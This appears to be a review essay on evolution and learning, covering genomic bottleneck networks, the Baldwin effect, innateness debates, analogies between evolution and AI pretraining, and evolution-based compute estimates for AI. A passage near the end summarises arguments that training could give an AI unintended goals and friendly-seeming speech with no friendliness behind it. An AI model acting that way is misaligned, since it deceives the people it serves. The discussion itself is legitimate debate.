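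Compression also changed how a simulated cheetah moved. Ordinary training often led it to tumble along on its head or slide on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. With the controlling network's weights compressed 4.9-fold, the cheetah ran normally. The researchers then increased gravity by half. The compressed network did badly at first but recovered after several hundred trials, much sooner than the uncompressed one, which had to unlearn its odd gaits.

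However, the generated network didn't learn any faster on the task it was built for. Its accuracy on the colour photographs followed the same curve as a random network's, but started further along it. Performing well before training and learning quickly are therefore separate abilities.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a network built from repeated modules. The network receives one bit at a time and has to report whether the number of ones among the last *n* bits is odd or even, for every *n* up to a limit *N*. This is the parity problem, in which partly correct rules earn no credit, so the researchers raise *N* one step at a time. A single module first learns the task for two bits. The program then adds a copy for three bits, another for four, and so on, without changing the connections inside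 the modules. Training only has to set the links from each module to the next and the output connections.

With 80 neurons per module, each link between modules contains 6,400 weights. Training the links directly up to *N* = 40 means learning about 243,000 weights for the links alone. If a small genomic network with three layers of 16 neurons generates the links instead, the number of trained parameters stays almost constant as *N* grows. The generated links have correlations between modules of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for directly trained links, so one rule evidently works for many modules. A second memory task gave the same pattern.

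Among networks with small modules, those generated by a genomic network were more robust to random noise added to their links. But the noise had the same absolute size in both cases while the weights differed in size, so part of this advantage may come from that difference. Some genomic networks also took much longer than others to begin learning, depending on their random starting weights.

Both studies used gradient descent to optimize the genome as well as the brain, so neither simulates natural selection. In Shuvaev and colleagues' work, the genome also copies what the brain has learned, which is Lamarckian inheritance, the passing on of acquired characteristics. They call this biologically unrealistic and say they chose it for efficiency. The experiments are good evidence that short descriptions of capable networks exist, but they don't show that blind mutation and selection could find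 them.

### How learning makes an isolated peak findable

In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning could guide evolution without Lamarckian inheritance, the direct inheritance of what a parent learned. An animal that can learn a useful behaviour survives even if its genes supply only part of that behaviour. Selection then favours genes that make the behaviour easier to learn, and eventually some that make learning it unnecessary. This is called the Baldwin effect. Hinton and Nowlan built the first computer model of it in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987).

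*How to Shift Bias* describes the model as a population of 1,000 individuals with 20 genes each. Each gene controls one switch. A 1 sets the switch correctly, a 0 sets it wrongly, and a ? leaves it open to learning. The switches are useless unless all 20 are right. An individual born with all 20 genes set to 1 has a fitness of 20, and one that never finds the right combination has a fitness of 1.

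Without the question marks, this is the 20-bit search again, except that one string is fitter than the rest and all the others are equally fit. There are about a million possible strings, so a random population of 1,000 has about a one in 1,000 chance of containing the right one. Even if an animal had it, its mate would be wrong in about ten places, and their offspring would probably lose the combination.

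When question marks are allowed, each animal gets up to 1,000 guesses in its lifetime. In each guess it sets all its open switches at random, and it stops when it finds the right combination. The sooner that happens, the higher its fitness. For an animal with no wrong genes and *k* open switches, each guess succeeds with probability 1/2ᵏ. The table shows the results for such animals, assuming fitness falls linearly from 20 to 1 with the number of guesses used.

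| Open switches | Chance of success in 1,000 guesses | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 12 | 22% | 3.1 |
| 9 | 86% | 11.6 |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 19.4 |
| 0 | correct from birth | 20 |

With learning, the fitness spike has slopes around it. An animal with eleven correct genes and nine open ones does far better than one with eight correct and twelve open, though neither was born with the solution. As Houghton (2024) puts it in *Cooperation as well as learning*, learning gives value to an incomplete set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

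Suppose that half the genes are initially question marks, and the rest are ones and zeros in equal numbers. About three of the 1,000 animals then have no wrong genes (zeros), and the chance that at least one animal finds the combination is 43%. An animal that succeeds early leaves many more offspring than the others, so zeros become rarer. Selection then favours ones over question marks, because they shorten the search.

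After 50 generations the average fitness was about 11.6, while without learning it would be about 1. On the straight-line scale, 11.6 is the score of an animal with nine switches still open, so genes had replaced only part of the learning. Progress probably slows because closing the last switches adds little fitness. In the table, going from nine open switches to five adds nearly eight points, but closing the last five adds only 0.6.

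In the model, learning reduces the number of generations evolution needs, but not the total number of guesses. A thousand animals making up to 1,000 guesses each can use a million guesses in one generation, about as many as it would take to try every possible string in turn. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) points out that no search method can find such an isolated peak efficiently unless something smooths the fitness landscape. Here the smoothing comes from a huge amount of trial and error within lifetimes. This suits animals, which can make many attempts in one life, better than a computer that has to use processing time for every attempt.

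The model also requires animals to recognize the right combination when they find it. Most real abilities have some value before they are complete, so selection can often build them gradually without help from learning. According to *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), later work on the model has found that the size of the Baldwin effect is sensitive to the kind of learning and the shape of the fitness landscape.

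### Selecting networks for what they can learn

Neural networks that learn by gradient descent allow a less artificial test than random guessing does. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) use a procedure they call evolutionary conditioning, which treats a network's starting weights as its genome. In each generation, every network trains on the task for a while, and its fitness is its performance afterwards. The program then discards the trained weights and makes the next generation by adding small random changes to the starting weights of the best three networks. Learning therefore affects which networks reproduce, but nothing learned passes to their offspring.

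In one task, a network had to associate things with their attributes, for instance that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing. A network with random starting weights needed 1,597 epochs on average to reach more than 99% accuracy, while one produced by 4,000 generations of evolutionary conditioning needed 148. But evolution did not improve performance before training, when error stayed flat or rose over the generations. On a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the evolved network kept the pole up for about 5 time steps before training, compared with about 7 for a random network and 1,000 for a fully trained one.

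Midler and Vazquez's networks started badly but learned fast, whereas those of Shuvaev and colleagues started well and learned at the ordinary rate. This is probably because Midler and Vazquez selected for performance after training, while Shuvaev and colleagues optimized performance before it.

Producing this saving also took a lot of training. A population of 100 networks, each training for 100 epochs in each of 4,000 generations, uses 40 million epochs. Each later network saves about 1,450 epochs, so total training would fall only after about 28,000 networks had learned the same task. Midler and Vazquez did not test whether the evolved weights speed up learning on any other task.

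*eLife* published the paper in August 2026 as a preprint with reviews, before any revision. Its editors called the study useful but the evidence incomplete, and said it was unclear how much the models differ from earlier ones. One reviewer asked for a comparison in which networks train a little, receive random noise and train again, without selection. Until someone runs that comparison, nobody can say how much of the speed-up came from selection.

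The other reviewer questioned the paper's claim to be new. Midler and Vazquez list Hinton and Nowlan's model among those that pass on learned weights, but its animals inherit question marks and have to learn afresh. The reviewer also named several earlier methods that evolve starting weights for gradient descent, along with Keesing and Stork's *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* (1990), which appears to show that the benefit depends strongly on how much data the networks learn from. To explain the odd combination of poor performance and fast learning, the reviewer suggested that evolution may have spread the network's internal responses to different items far apart, leaving gradient descent only the easier task of attaching the right attributes to each.

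### When innate skill fails to catch up

If evolution gradually makes the abilities that animals learn innate, innate skill should rise towards learned skill. Le (2026) tracked both across generations of genetic programming in *Relocating Nonlinearity*. Each evolved program turned an input into a single number, and a separate learner predicted the answer from that number. The learners ranged from linear regression to random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Every candidate program got a freshly fitted learner, and the program's fitness was the accuracy of that learner's predictions. As in evolutionary conditioning, offspring inherited nothing from the learner's training. A program's innate skill was how well its own output matched the answer.

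Le ran nine problems under seven conditions, one of which had no learner. Innate skill caught up in only four of the 63 combinations, and three of those had no learner, so innate and final skill were the same by definition. Evolution therefore took over from the learner in only one of the 54 combinations that had one. The gap between learned and innate skill grew in 44 of the 63 combinations.

The clearest case is four-bit parity with a random forest. Over 100 generations, the best program's accuracy with the learner rose from 71% to 100%, while its accuracy without the learner fell from 71% to 39%. This makes sense if the program and the learner divide the work. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, a program that adds them up produces one of five totals, and the right answer alternates from one total to the next. A random forest can learn that alternation from examples. The total is a poor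 answer on its own, but selection no longer penalizes this because the learner makes up for it.

Le explains the result with a 1996 argument by Giles Mayley. Learning helps evolution by smoothing the fitness landscape, but it also shields genes from selection by compensating for their faults. Genes take over from learning only if learning reduces fitness enough to outweigh this shielding. Learning carried no penalty in Le's experiments because only the final predictions counted. Midler and Vazquez also scored their networks only after training, which may be why innate skill never appeared in their experiments. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, every guess reduced fitness, and genes did take over part of the job.

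Real animals usually risk dying while they are still learning a skill. Shuvaev and colleagues use a small model in which the risk of dying at each step is proportional to the share of mistakes. If an animal that always fails has a 10% chance of dying at each step, one that is right 10% of the time has a 9% chance, and one that is right 94% of the time has a 0.6% chance. Within several dozen generations of their simulation, animals born skilled completely replaced those that had to learn everything. They note that the model doesn't explain why young mammals stay helpless for so long. Parental care may be part of the reason, since protecting the young while they learn weakens the pressure to be born skilled.

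## Whether innate capacities are outputs of optimisation, and what corresponds to evolution in AI training

An ability is innate if it develops without the animal having to learn it, even if selection never favoured it. To be an output of selection, it must also have led ancestors with more of it to leave more offspring. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) describes closely related species of deer mice that dig burrows of very different length and complexity. Pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents, so the difference is innate. These results don't show whether long tunnels saved mice from predators, came along with some other useful trait, or spread by chance.

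### Adaptation and its rivals

Language is the ability people have argued about most. In *Natural Language and Natural Selection* (1990), Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom argued that it evolved by natural selection. They claimed that selection is the only known natural process that can produce an organ like the eye, whose many parts work together to do something useful and improbable, and that grammar fits this description. A speaker has to turn a thought about who did what to whom, and when, into a single string of sounds from which a listener can recover it. Word order, case endings, tense and pronouns each do part of that job. Partial grammars would also have been useful, because a listener gains from each distinction a speaker can mark, such as whether people eat a certain animal or the animal eats people.

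Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had attacked this style of reasoning in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). A dome set on four round arches unavoidably leaves tapering triangular gaps between the arches. In St Mark's in Venice, the mosaics in these gaps fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around them. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists divided animals into traits, made up an advantage for each one, and made up another if that failed, without asking whether the trait was a by-product of something else. Reading is clearly a by-product. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and most people could not read until recently, so selection for reading cannot have built the brain circuits that readers use. Gould later suggested that language itself might be a by-product of a brain that selection had enlarged for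 other reasons.

Genetic drift can also spread a trait, but it is a poor explanation for complicated ones. Animals carry two copies of each gene, so a new variant in a population of 10,000 starts as one copy among 20,000. If it has no effect on fitness, its chance of spreading to everyone is one in 20,000. By the usual approximation for such a population, a variant that gives its carriers a 1% advantage has a chance of about 2%, which is 400 times higher. If an ability depends on ten variants, each giving a 1% advantage by itself, all ten are 400¹⁰, or about 10²⁶, times more likely to spread by selection than by drift. Drift is more plausible for traits that need only one or two genetic changes.

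Developmental constraint limits the variants that selection has to work with. Almost all mammals have seven neck vertebrae, including long-necked giraffes and short-necked whales. Mutations that change the number tend to cause other defects, so seven persists even where another number might make a better neck. Some features that all human minds share could similarly reflect constraints on how brains grow.

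Noam Chomsky holds that language is innate but doubts that gradual selection for communication produced it. In *Why Only Us* (2016), he and Robert Berwick propose that a small genetic change, within roughly the last 200,000 years, gave someone's brain an operation they call Merge. Merge joins two items into a unit and can join that unit to others without limit, as when "the dog" becomes part of "chased the dog". They think Merge first improved thought, and that people connected it to speech later. On this account, selection may have spread Merge but did not build it step by step.

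These accounts predict different evidence:

| Account | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| Adaptation | Many genes affect the ability and show signs of selection; unrelated species evolve it in similar conditions |
| By-product | The ability appears wherever some other trait does, and its genes act through that trait |
| Drift | Related species differ in ways unconnected with how they live, and the DNA shows no sign of selection |
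| Developmental constraint | Mutations cannot change the feature without damaging something else |
| Sudden change | One genetic difference has a very large effect, and the ability has no intermediate forms |

The genetic evidence on language has been less decisive than researchers once hoped. Damage to one copy of the gene *FOXP2* causes severe speech difficulties, and in 2002 Wolfgang Enard and colleagues reported signs of recent selection on it in humans. When Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues repeated the analysis with genomes from more varied populations, the signs disappeared (*No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, 2018). Bart de Boer and colleagues offer some theoretical evidence against a sudden change in *Evolutionary dynamics do not motivate a single-mutant theory of human language* (2020), where they calculated that many changes with small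 benefits are a more likely route to language than one change with a huge benefit.

Pinker and Bloom's argument from design is harder to assess, because genes may not be the only things under selection. Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argued in *Language as Shaped by the Brain* (2008) that languages evolve too. Children pass on the forms they find easy to learn and use, so over many generations languages come to fit brains that selection never adapted for grammar. If so, Pinker and Bloom were right that selection shaped grammar, but much of that selection acted on words and constructions rather than on genes.

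### What evolution puts into a brain

Zador argues that the genome encodes most animal behaviour, partly because some abilities appear so early in life. Colts can walk a few hours after birth, squirrels can leap between trees within months, and spiders can hunt from birth. He also compares children with neural networks that learn from labelled examples. One system that answers questions about pictures needed more than ten million labelled examples. A child asking one question a second would need almost four months without sleep to collect as many. Zador accepts that animals may also learn a great deal from unlabelled experience, but thinks even a very clever learning algorithm could not explain what newborns can do, because they have had too little time to learn.

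He doesn't claim that innate behaviour replaces learning. A fruit-eating animal might evolve a tendency to look for trees, but each individual has to learn where the local groves are. When young rats first explore an open space, their brains immediately start to map it by forming place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. The tendency to form this map is innate, but its contents depend on the place.

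Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks evolution mainly designed a learning algorithm and the signals that direct it. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he hypothesises that more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch, meaning that it begins like a neural network with random weights or an empty memory. Genes still determine its learning rules and general layout. *Two subsystems*, the next post in the series, calls this part the Learning Subsystem and contrasts it with a much smaller Steering Subsystem. His preprint *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* locates specific evolved reflexes in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which belong to the Steering Subsystem. This subsystem also supplies rewards, and can act by itself when an animal needs some behaviour from birth. Adam Marblestone supports this division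 in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. He had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific cost functions, signals that train different parts of the cortex to learn what the animal needs.

Zador's "most" refers to behaviours across the animal kingdom, where insects and other short-lived animals do nearly everything by instinct. Byrnes's 90% refers to brain tissue in humans, who have an unusually long childhood. Most animal behaviour could be innate even if most of the human brain learns from scratch. They do seem to disagree about whether the cortex's wiring contains specific knowledge before any experience.

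Newborn walking doesn't settle this, because it may not need the cortex. Circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem generate the rhythm of walking, and a cat can walk on a treadmill after surgeons disconnect the higher parts of its brain. The age at which an animal first walks is also a poor guide to how much it had to learn. Martin Garwicz, Maria Christensson and Elia Psouni compared 24 species in *A unifying model for timing of walking onset in humans and other mammals* (2009). They found that adult brain size predicted most of the variation in the time from conception to first walking, and that humans fitted the pattern. A colt is born at a later stage of brain development than a baby. Maturation therefore probably matters for human walking too, although babies also practise for months.

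The evidence on whether face recognition in the cortex is innate is mixed. Zador cites monkeys that had never seen a face and preferred faces to other objects at first sight. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) lists recognising face-like objects in the womb among the abilities that seem to be built into human development. A crude detector outside the cortex, which responds to two dark patches above a third, could explain such preferences. It would also direct a baby's eyes to faces, so that the cortex could learn the rest. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation* (2017), Michael Arcaro and colleagues raised monkeys that saw no faces and found that they did not develop the usual face areas in their cortex. These monkeys also looked more at hands than at faces, which conflicts with the result Zador cites. But in *Visual experience is not required for the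 development of face selectivity in the lateral fusiform gyrus* (2020), N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues found a face area in the usual place in people blind from birth, who explored model faces by touch. Innate connections may determine where the area forms, and experience may determine what its neurons respond to.

Children learn whichever language they grow up with, so vocabulary isn't innate. But children can also add structure that was missing from what they heard or saw. Deaf children who met in Nicaraguan schools from the late 1970s turned a mixture of gestures into a sign language with its own grammar. Language models can learn grammar without any innate grammar, given enough text. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy* (October 2025). A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, around 100,000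 times fewer. Children must therefore have some advantage, which could be innate grammar, a better learning algorithm or richer experience.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, favours the explanation that people have a better learning algorithm. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he said there was a strong case that evolution had equipped people well for vision, hearing and movement, because their ancestors needed these for many millions of years. Mathematics and programming are too recent for that, yet people still learn them quickly and reliably, which suggests to him that they "might have just better machine learning, period". This is good evidence against innate knowledge of algebra, but weaker evidence for a single general algorithm, because people could learn mathematics by reusing older abilities to judge quantities, find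 their way and understand language.

Sutskever also described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever interprets emotions as an evolved value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. This fits Byrnes's idea that evolution supplies the signals that direct learning.

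Social desires are harder to explain this way. Genes can connect the receptor for a pleasant smell to the neurons that deliver reward, but no receptor detects good standing in the community. The brain has to infer that from many pieces of learned information, yet nearly everyone cares about it. Sutskever once considered whether genes mark a fixed location in the cortex whose activity counts as reward. He rejected the idea because children who lose half their brain still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half, and he said he knew of no good hypothesis. Perhaps innate detectors for simple cues such as smiles provide the first rewards, and the cortex learns which situations lead to them.

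### What plays evolution's part in AI training

Most large language models begin with pretraining, a long phase in which they learn to predict text. If evolution supplies animals with knowledge and skills, pretraining is the closest thing to it in AI. If evolution mainly supplies a learning algorithm and rewards, its counterpart is the researchers who write the code, and pretraining corresponds to childhood. Needing trillions of tokens of training data looks like a serious defect if pretraining is compared with a childhood, but it may not if the comparison is with hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

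Andrej Karpathy, an early researcher at OpenAI, compares pretraining to evolution, with reservations. He told Patel that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, and that reinforcement learning doesn't explain this ability, which is "baked in". Pretraining similarly gives a model a lot of knowledge and intelligence to start from. He calls it "crappy evolution" because it is the version of evolution that people can carry out. But he is wary of comparing models with animals. Companies train models to imitate documents written by humans, so he says they are building "ghosts or spirits".

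Patel objected that evolution gives an animal a way to find knowledge, while pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that a model memorizes facts during pretraining but also acquires general procedures. One of these is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new pattern from the input text without any change to the model's weights. He suspects that the memorized facts hinder the model, and would like to remove many of them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

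If pretraining is like evolution, in-context learning is like learning within a lifetime. To show how different pretraining and in-context learning are, Patel calculated that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of training data, but uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token it is currently reading, 35 million times as much. That ratio compares storage space and is weak evidence about learning, because a token carries at most about 17 bits however much memory the model uses to hold it.

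In Patel's early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, Anthropic's chief executive described pretraining as "somewhere between the process of humans learning and the process of human evolution". Models start from random weights, while a human brain starts with its regions already connected to their inputs and outputs, so some of the data has to make up for what people inherit. Amodei called the difference in data between models and humans a puzzle but guessed that it probably doesn't matter. Patel asked why companies still build practice environments to teach models particular office programs if models learn so well in context. Amodei answered that the environments are meant to make training broad enough for general skills to emerge. He had seen this happen with text. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary writing and generalized poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of the web and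 did much better.

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an essay Byrnes wrote after the release of GPT-3, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It matches the genome to the code that builds and trains an AI, learning within a lifetime to the training run, and an adult's thinking to the trained model. The scheme leaves out evolution because, in Byrnes's view, engineers have "usurped" its role.

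Byrnes expected this to continue because automated search suits things that run quickly and are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier, for example, can run thousands of times a second and has to capture many details about the shapes and colours of trucks. A learning algorithm rests on a few simple principles, but testing one can take weeks on a supercomputer. He therefore expected people to invent the main algorithm and use search only to adjust its settings. In support, he noted that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm. Automated searches have since found some competitive ones, which weakens the historical argument, but the computation needed for each test remains an obstacle. In-context learning also complicates his argument, because gradient descent produced it without anyone designing it. Byrnes acknowledged this for GPT-3 but doubted that this kind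 of learning would be enough for AGI.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, rejects even the idea that pretraining gives a model useful prior knowledge. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he argued that prior knowledge has to be a first guess about a truth, which experience can later confirm or correct. He thinks a model that imitates text has no goal in the world, so nothing makes one of its statements right and another wrong. He also argued that nothing in nature resembles training on examples of correct behaviour. Infants, he said, wave their arms and see what happens, and "Squirrels don't go to school." Patel replied that children imitate their elders, and that nobody could work out how to hunt seals in the Arctic without doing so. Sutton accepted this but considered imitation a small addition to trial and error.

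Sutton is close to Byrnes in crediting researchers when a network generalizes well. "The researchers did it", he said, because gradient descent only finds some solution to the training problems. People try different designs and keep the ones that transfer to new problems, which makes the research community itself a kind of evolutionary search. Amodei's account of GPT-2 suggests that design is not the full explanation, since broader data also improved generalization, although people chose the data too.

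Sutskever told Patel, "I don't think there is a human analog to pre-training." When Patel suggested childhood and evolution, Sutskever agreed that pretraining tries to do what both do, but he saw large differences. He said a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model has, and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply.

The comparison between evolution and AI training is awkward partly because animals and AI systems inherit different things. A child inherits its parents' genes but has to learn for itself what they learned. Sutton pointed out that developers can start a new network from a copy of a trained one, which he expects to save an enormous amount of learning. Pretraining resembles learning within a lifetime because it changes the network's connections directly in response to data. But every copy of the network inherits the results intact, whereas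 animals inherit only the results of evolution.

### From human goals to the goals of AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base a warning about AI on human evolution in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Selection favoured our ancestors only for passing on their genes, but people want sweet food, sex and friendship for their own sake, and they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Those desires led to surviving children in the conditions where they evolved, so selection favoured them as much as it would have favoured a desire for fitness that produced the same behaviour. Gradient descent similarly keeps whatever does well in training, so a capable AI may come to want things its developers never intended. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement, adds that training is unlikely to reproduce human kindness by luck.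 A small genome favours simple solutions, and making people genuine friends is a simple way to make them seem friendly. Gradient descent can store a huge number of friendly patterns of speech without any friendship behind them. This difference also makes human evolution weaker evidence for the book's main warning.

Quintin Pope thinks that arguments like Yudkowsky and Soares's compare AI training with the wrong process. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI: inner alignment* (2022), he argued that evolution shaped people's learning machinery and reward circuits, and that their values then formed during their lives. Training a network is more like that second process, so the relevant evidence is how closely people's values follow their own rewards. That match is much better. People who enjoy ice cream, for example, usually come to want it. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp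 left turn* (2023), Pope makes a related point about abilities. Each generation of animals goes through many billions of learning steps, but what it learned is lost when it dies. Human abilities could therefore leap ahead once culture began to preserve some of that learning, whereas AI training already keeps what the network learns.

If Pope is right, contraception corresponds to a gap between what developers want and what they reward. Developers can watch for that gap and change the reward during training, which natural selection could not do. Patel suggested that human emotions might count as a success, because these old drives still steer people in a world very different from the one they evolved in. But people's values don't simply copy their rewards. Many people refuse drugs they know they would enjoy, and many addicts wish they didn't want the drugs they take. Pope's reply weakens the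 evidence from evolution, but learning within a lifetime can still produce goals that differ from what was rewarded.

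## What it would cost to repeat evolution by computer

Natural selection built human intelligence without understanding anything about it. Many people have concluded that engineers, who can understand what they build, should manage it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued this way from the 1970s and compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people achieved it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises:

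1. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

It follows that people can probably produce human-level AI before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two arguments of this form in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* In the first, evolution's success shows that the problem is not too hard, and engineers will solve it by whatever method suits them. This requires some optimism about engineers, based on evidence other than evolution. In the second, engineers use evolution itself, on computers fast enough to match the selection that happened in nature. Whether that is possible depends on how much computation it would take. Both arguments assume that intelligence did not evolve on Earth by extraordinary luck.

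### Whether Earth was lucky

Every civilization that studies its own past will find that evolution produced intelligence, whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because nobody exists on the other planets to notice the failures. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. If the rate is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, a simulation of one Earth would almost certainly produce nothing intelligent, and simulating enough planets would take an absurd amount of computation.

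The size of evolution's search on Earth doesn't establish how large a search is needed to produce intelligence. The computer scientist Eric Baum estimated that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived, far too few to find intelligence by trying genomes at random. But Shulman and Bostrom note that he left out other planets, and with enough planets, intelligence would arise on some by luck alone.

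Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main approaches with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms and find that its number is 10 or lower.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers who actually exist in some reference class, such as all intelligent beings. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. A low number is certain under heads but has only a 1% chance under tails, so seeing one raises the probability of heads to 100/101. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails then starts out 100 times as likely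 as heads, and seeing a low room number makes the two equally likely.

Under self-indication, someone who began undecided should be practically sure that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many beings in our position. Contrary evidence of a trillion trillion to one would make no real difference. Many people are suspicious of settling a question about biology with so little biology. The same reasoning makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, provided that this had any chance of being true beforehand. But self-indication doesn't favour the very easiest evolution, because if intelligence usually appeared early in a planet's life, few civilizations would find themselves, as we do, on a planet 4.5 billion years old.

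Under self-sampling, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence either way. Only things that observers could have failed to find can provide evidence. For example, if echolocation exists on either 1% or 100% of planets like ours, finding it on Earth favours the higher figure by 100 to 1, because people could have evolved without bats.

Clever animals have also evolved outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large brains and good memories, and they use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and those of elephants about 100 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Humans could have evolved without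 any of these animals, so the route from a simple worm to a crow probably isn't extraordinarily difficult.

This evidence leaves the earliest and latest steps toward human intelligence uncertain. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so neurons could have evolved by luck. (Some biologists now think that comb jellies evolved theirs separately, which would make this less likely.) The ancestor may also have had some less visible advantage. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but always with opsins, light-sensitive proteins that were already present. Only the human line has reached human-level intelligence. The last steps may be very hard, or the first species to complete them may drive its rivals to extinction. A crow's brain may also work in a way that doesn't scale up, just as a chess program can't be enlarged into a general intelligence.

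The timing of evolution gives some information about the parts of it that convergence doesn't cover. The economist Robin Hanson imagined someone who has an hour to open five locks by trial and error. Some of the locks take 10 or 100 hours on average. Among the attempts that succeed, the hard locks all take about the same time on average, because an attempt succeeds only if every lock happens to open quickly. The time left at the end has about the same average, so it indicates how many hard locks there were but not how hard they were.

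The physicist Brandon Carter had already applied this idea to evolution. If intelligence requires *n* steps in sequence, each very unlikely to happen while a planet stays habitable, the chance of completing them all by time *t* grows in proportion to *t*ⁿ. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period *T*, the share that finish by time *t* is

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n.$$

The brightening Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable in about 1.1 billion years, so evolution has used roughly 80% of the 5.5 billion years available to it. If intelligence requires three hard steps, 51% of the planets that evolve it would do so this early. The share falls to 21% with seven steps, as Hanson calculated, to about 1% with 20, and to two in ten billion with 100. Human intelligence is therefore very unlikely to have depended on hundreds of hard steps.

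But a few steps could each be arbitrarily unlikely. On planets where both happened, a step that takes 10 billion years on average would leave the same record as one that takes 10¹⁰⁰ years. Carter himself concluded that intelligent life is rare. He saw no reason why the typical time for it to evolve should match the lifetime of a star, and a much shorter time would make our late arrival strange, so he inferred that the typical time is much longer. This reasoning is weaker if the delay had an ordinary cause, such as the hundreds of millions of years that microbes needed to fill the air with oxygen.

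For AI, it matters more where the hard steps were than whether there were any. A hard step in the evolution of cells or neurons would matter less, because engineers don't have to invent the cell and have had a rough working substitute for neurons for decades. Shulman and Bostrom also argue that there was very probably no more than one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. They conclude that self-indication strongly supports the assumption that intelligence wasn't exceedingly hard to evolve, and that self-sampling gives it perhaps moderate support.

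### Counting the neurons

If one Earth is enough, the computation needed to repeat evolution depends on how much of Earth must be simulated. Because computers run on electricity, a simulation can leave out the evolution of the chemistry by which cells obtain energy, which may have taken much of the selection in Earth's history. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count only animals with nervous systems, and assume that evaluating each animal's fitness requires simulating its brain.

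The estimate starts with about 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time and counts each as having 10⁵ neurons, like a fruit fly. This is generous, since most insects are smaller. The total is 10²⁴ neurons, and multiplying by ten to cover all other animals gives 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million of them, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons in all.

The amount of computation needed per neuron is much less certain. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second of simulated time. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour, takes 1.2 million. More detailed models take up to 10,000 times more than that, while models that lump neurons together take up to 1,000 times less than the simple one. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year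 would take a computer running at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, though their own factors give 10³⁴ at the low end. The fastest computer they knew of ran at 10¹⁶. At the rate of progress they assumed, a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, a century would increase speed by a factor of only 10¹⁵.

Multiplying these speeds by the 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year gives the total computation, which is about 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP with the simple neuron model.

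The better-known figure is lower. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, wanted to predict when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive, meaning AI that could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. She estimated the computation needed to train it in six ways, each based on a quantity from biology. The largest of the six, her evolution anchor, is the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons:

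$$10^{16}\ \text{seconds}\times 10^{21}\ \text{animals}\times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP per second}=10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

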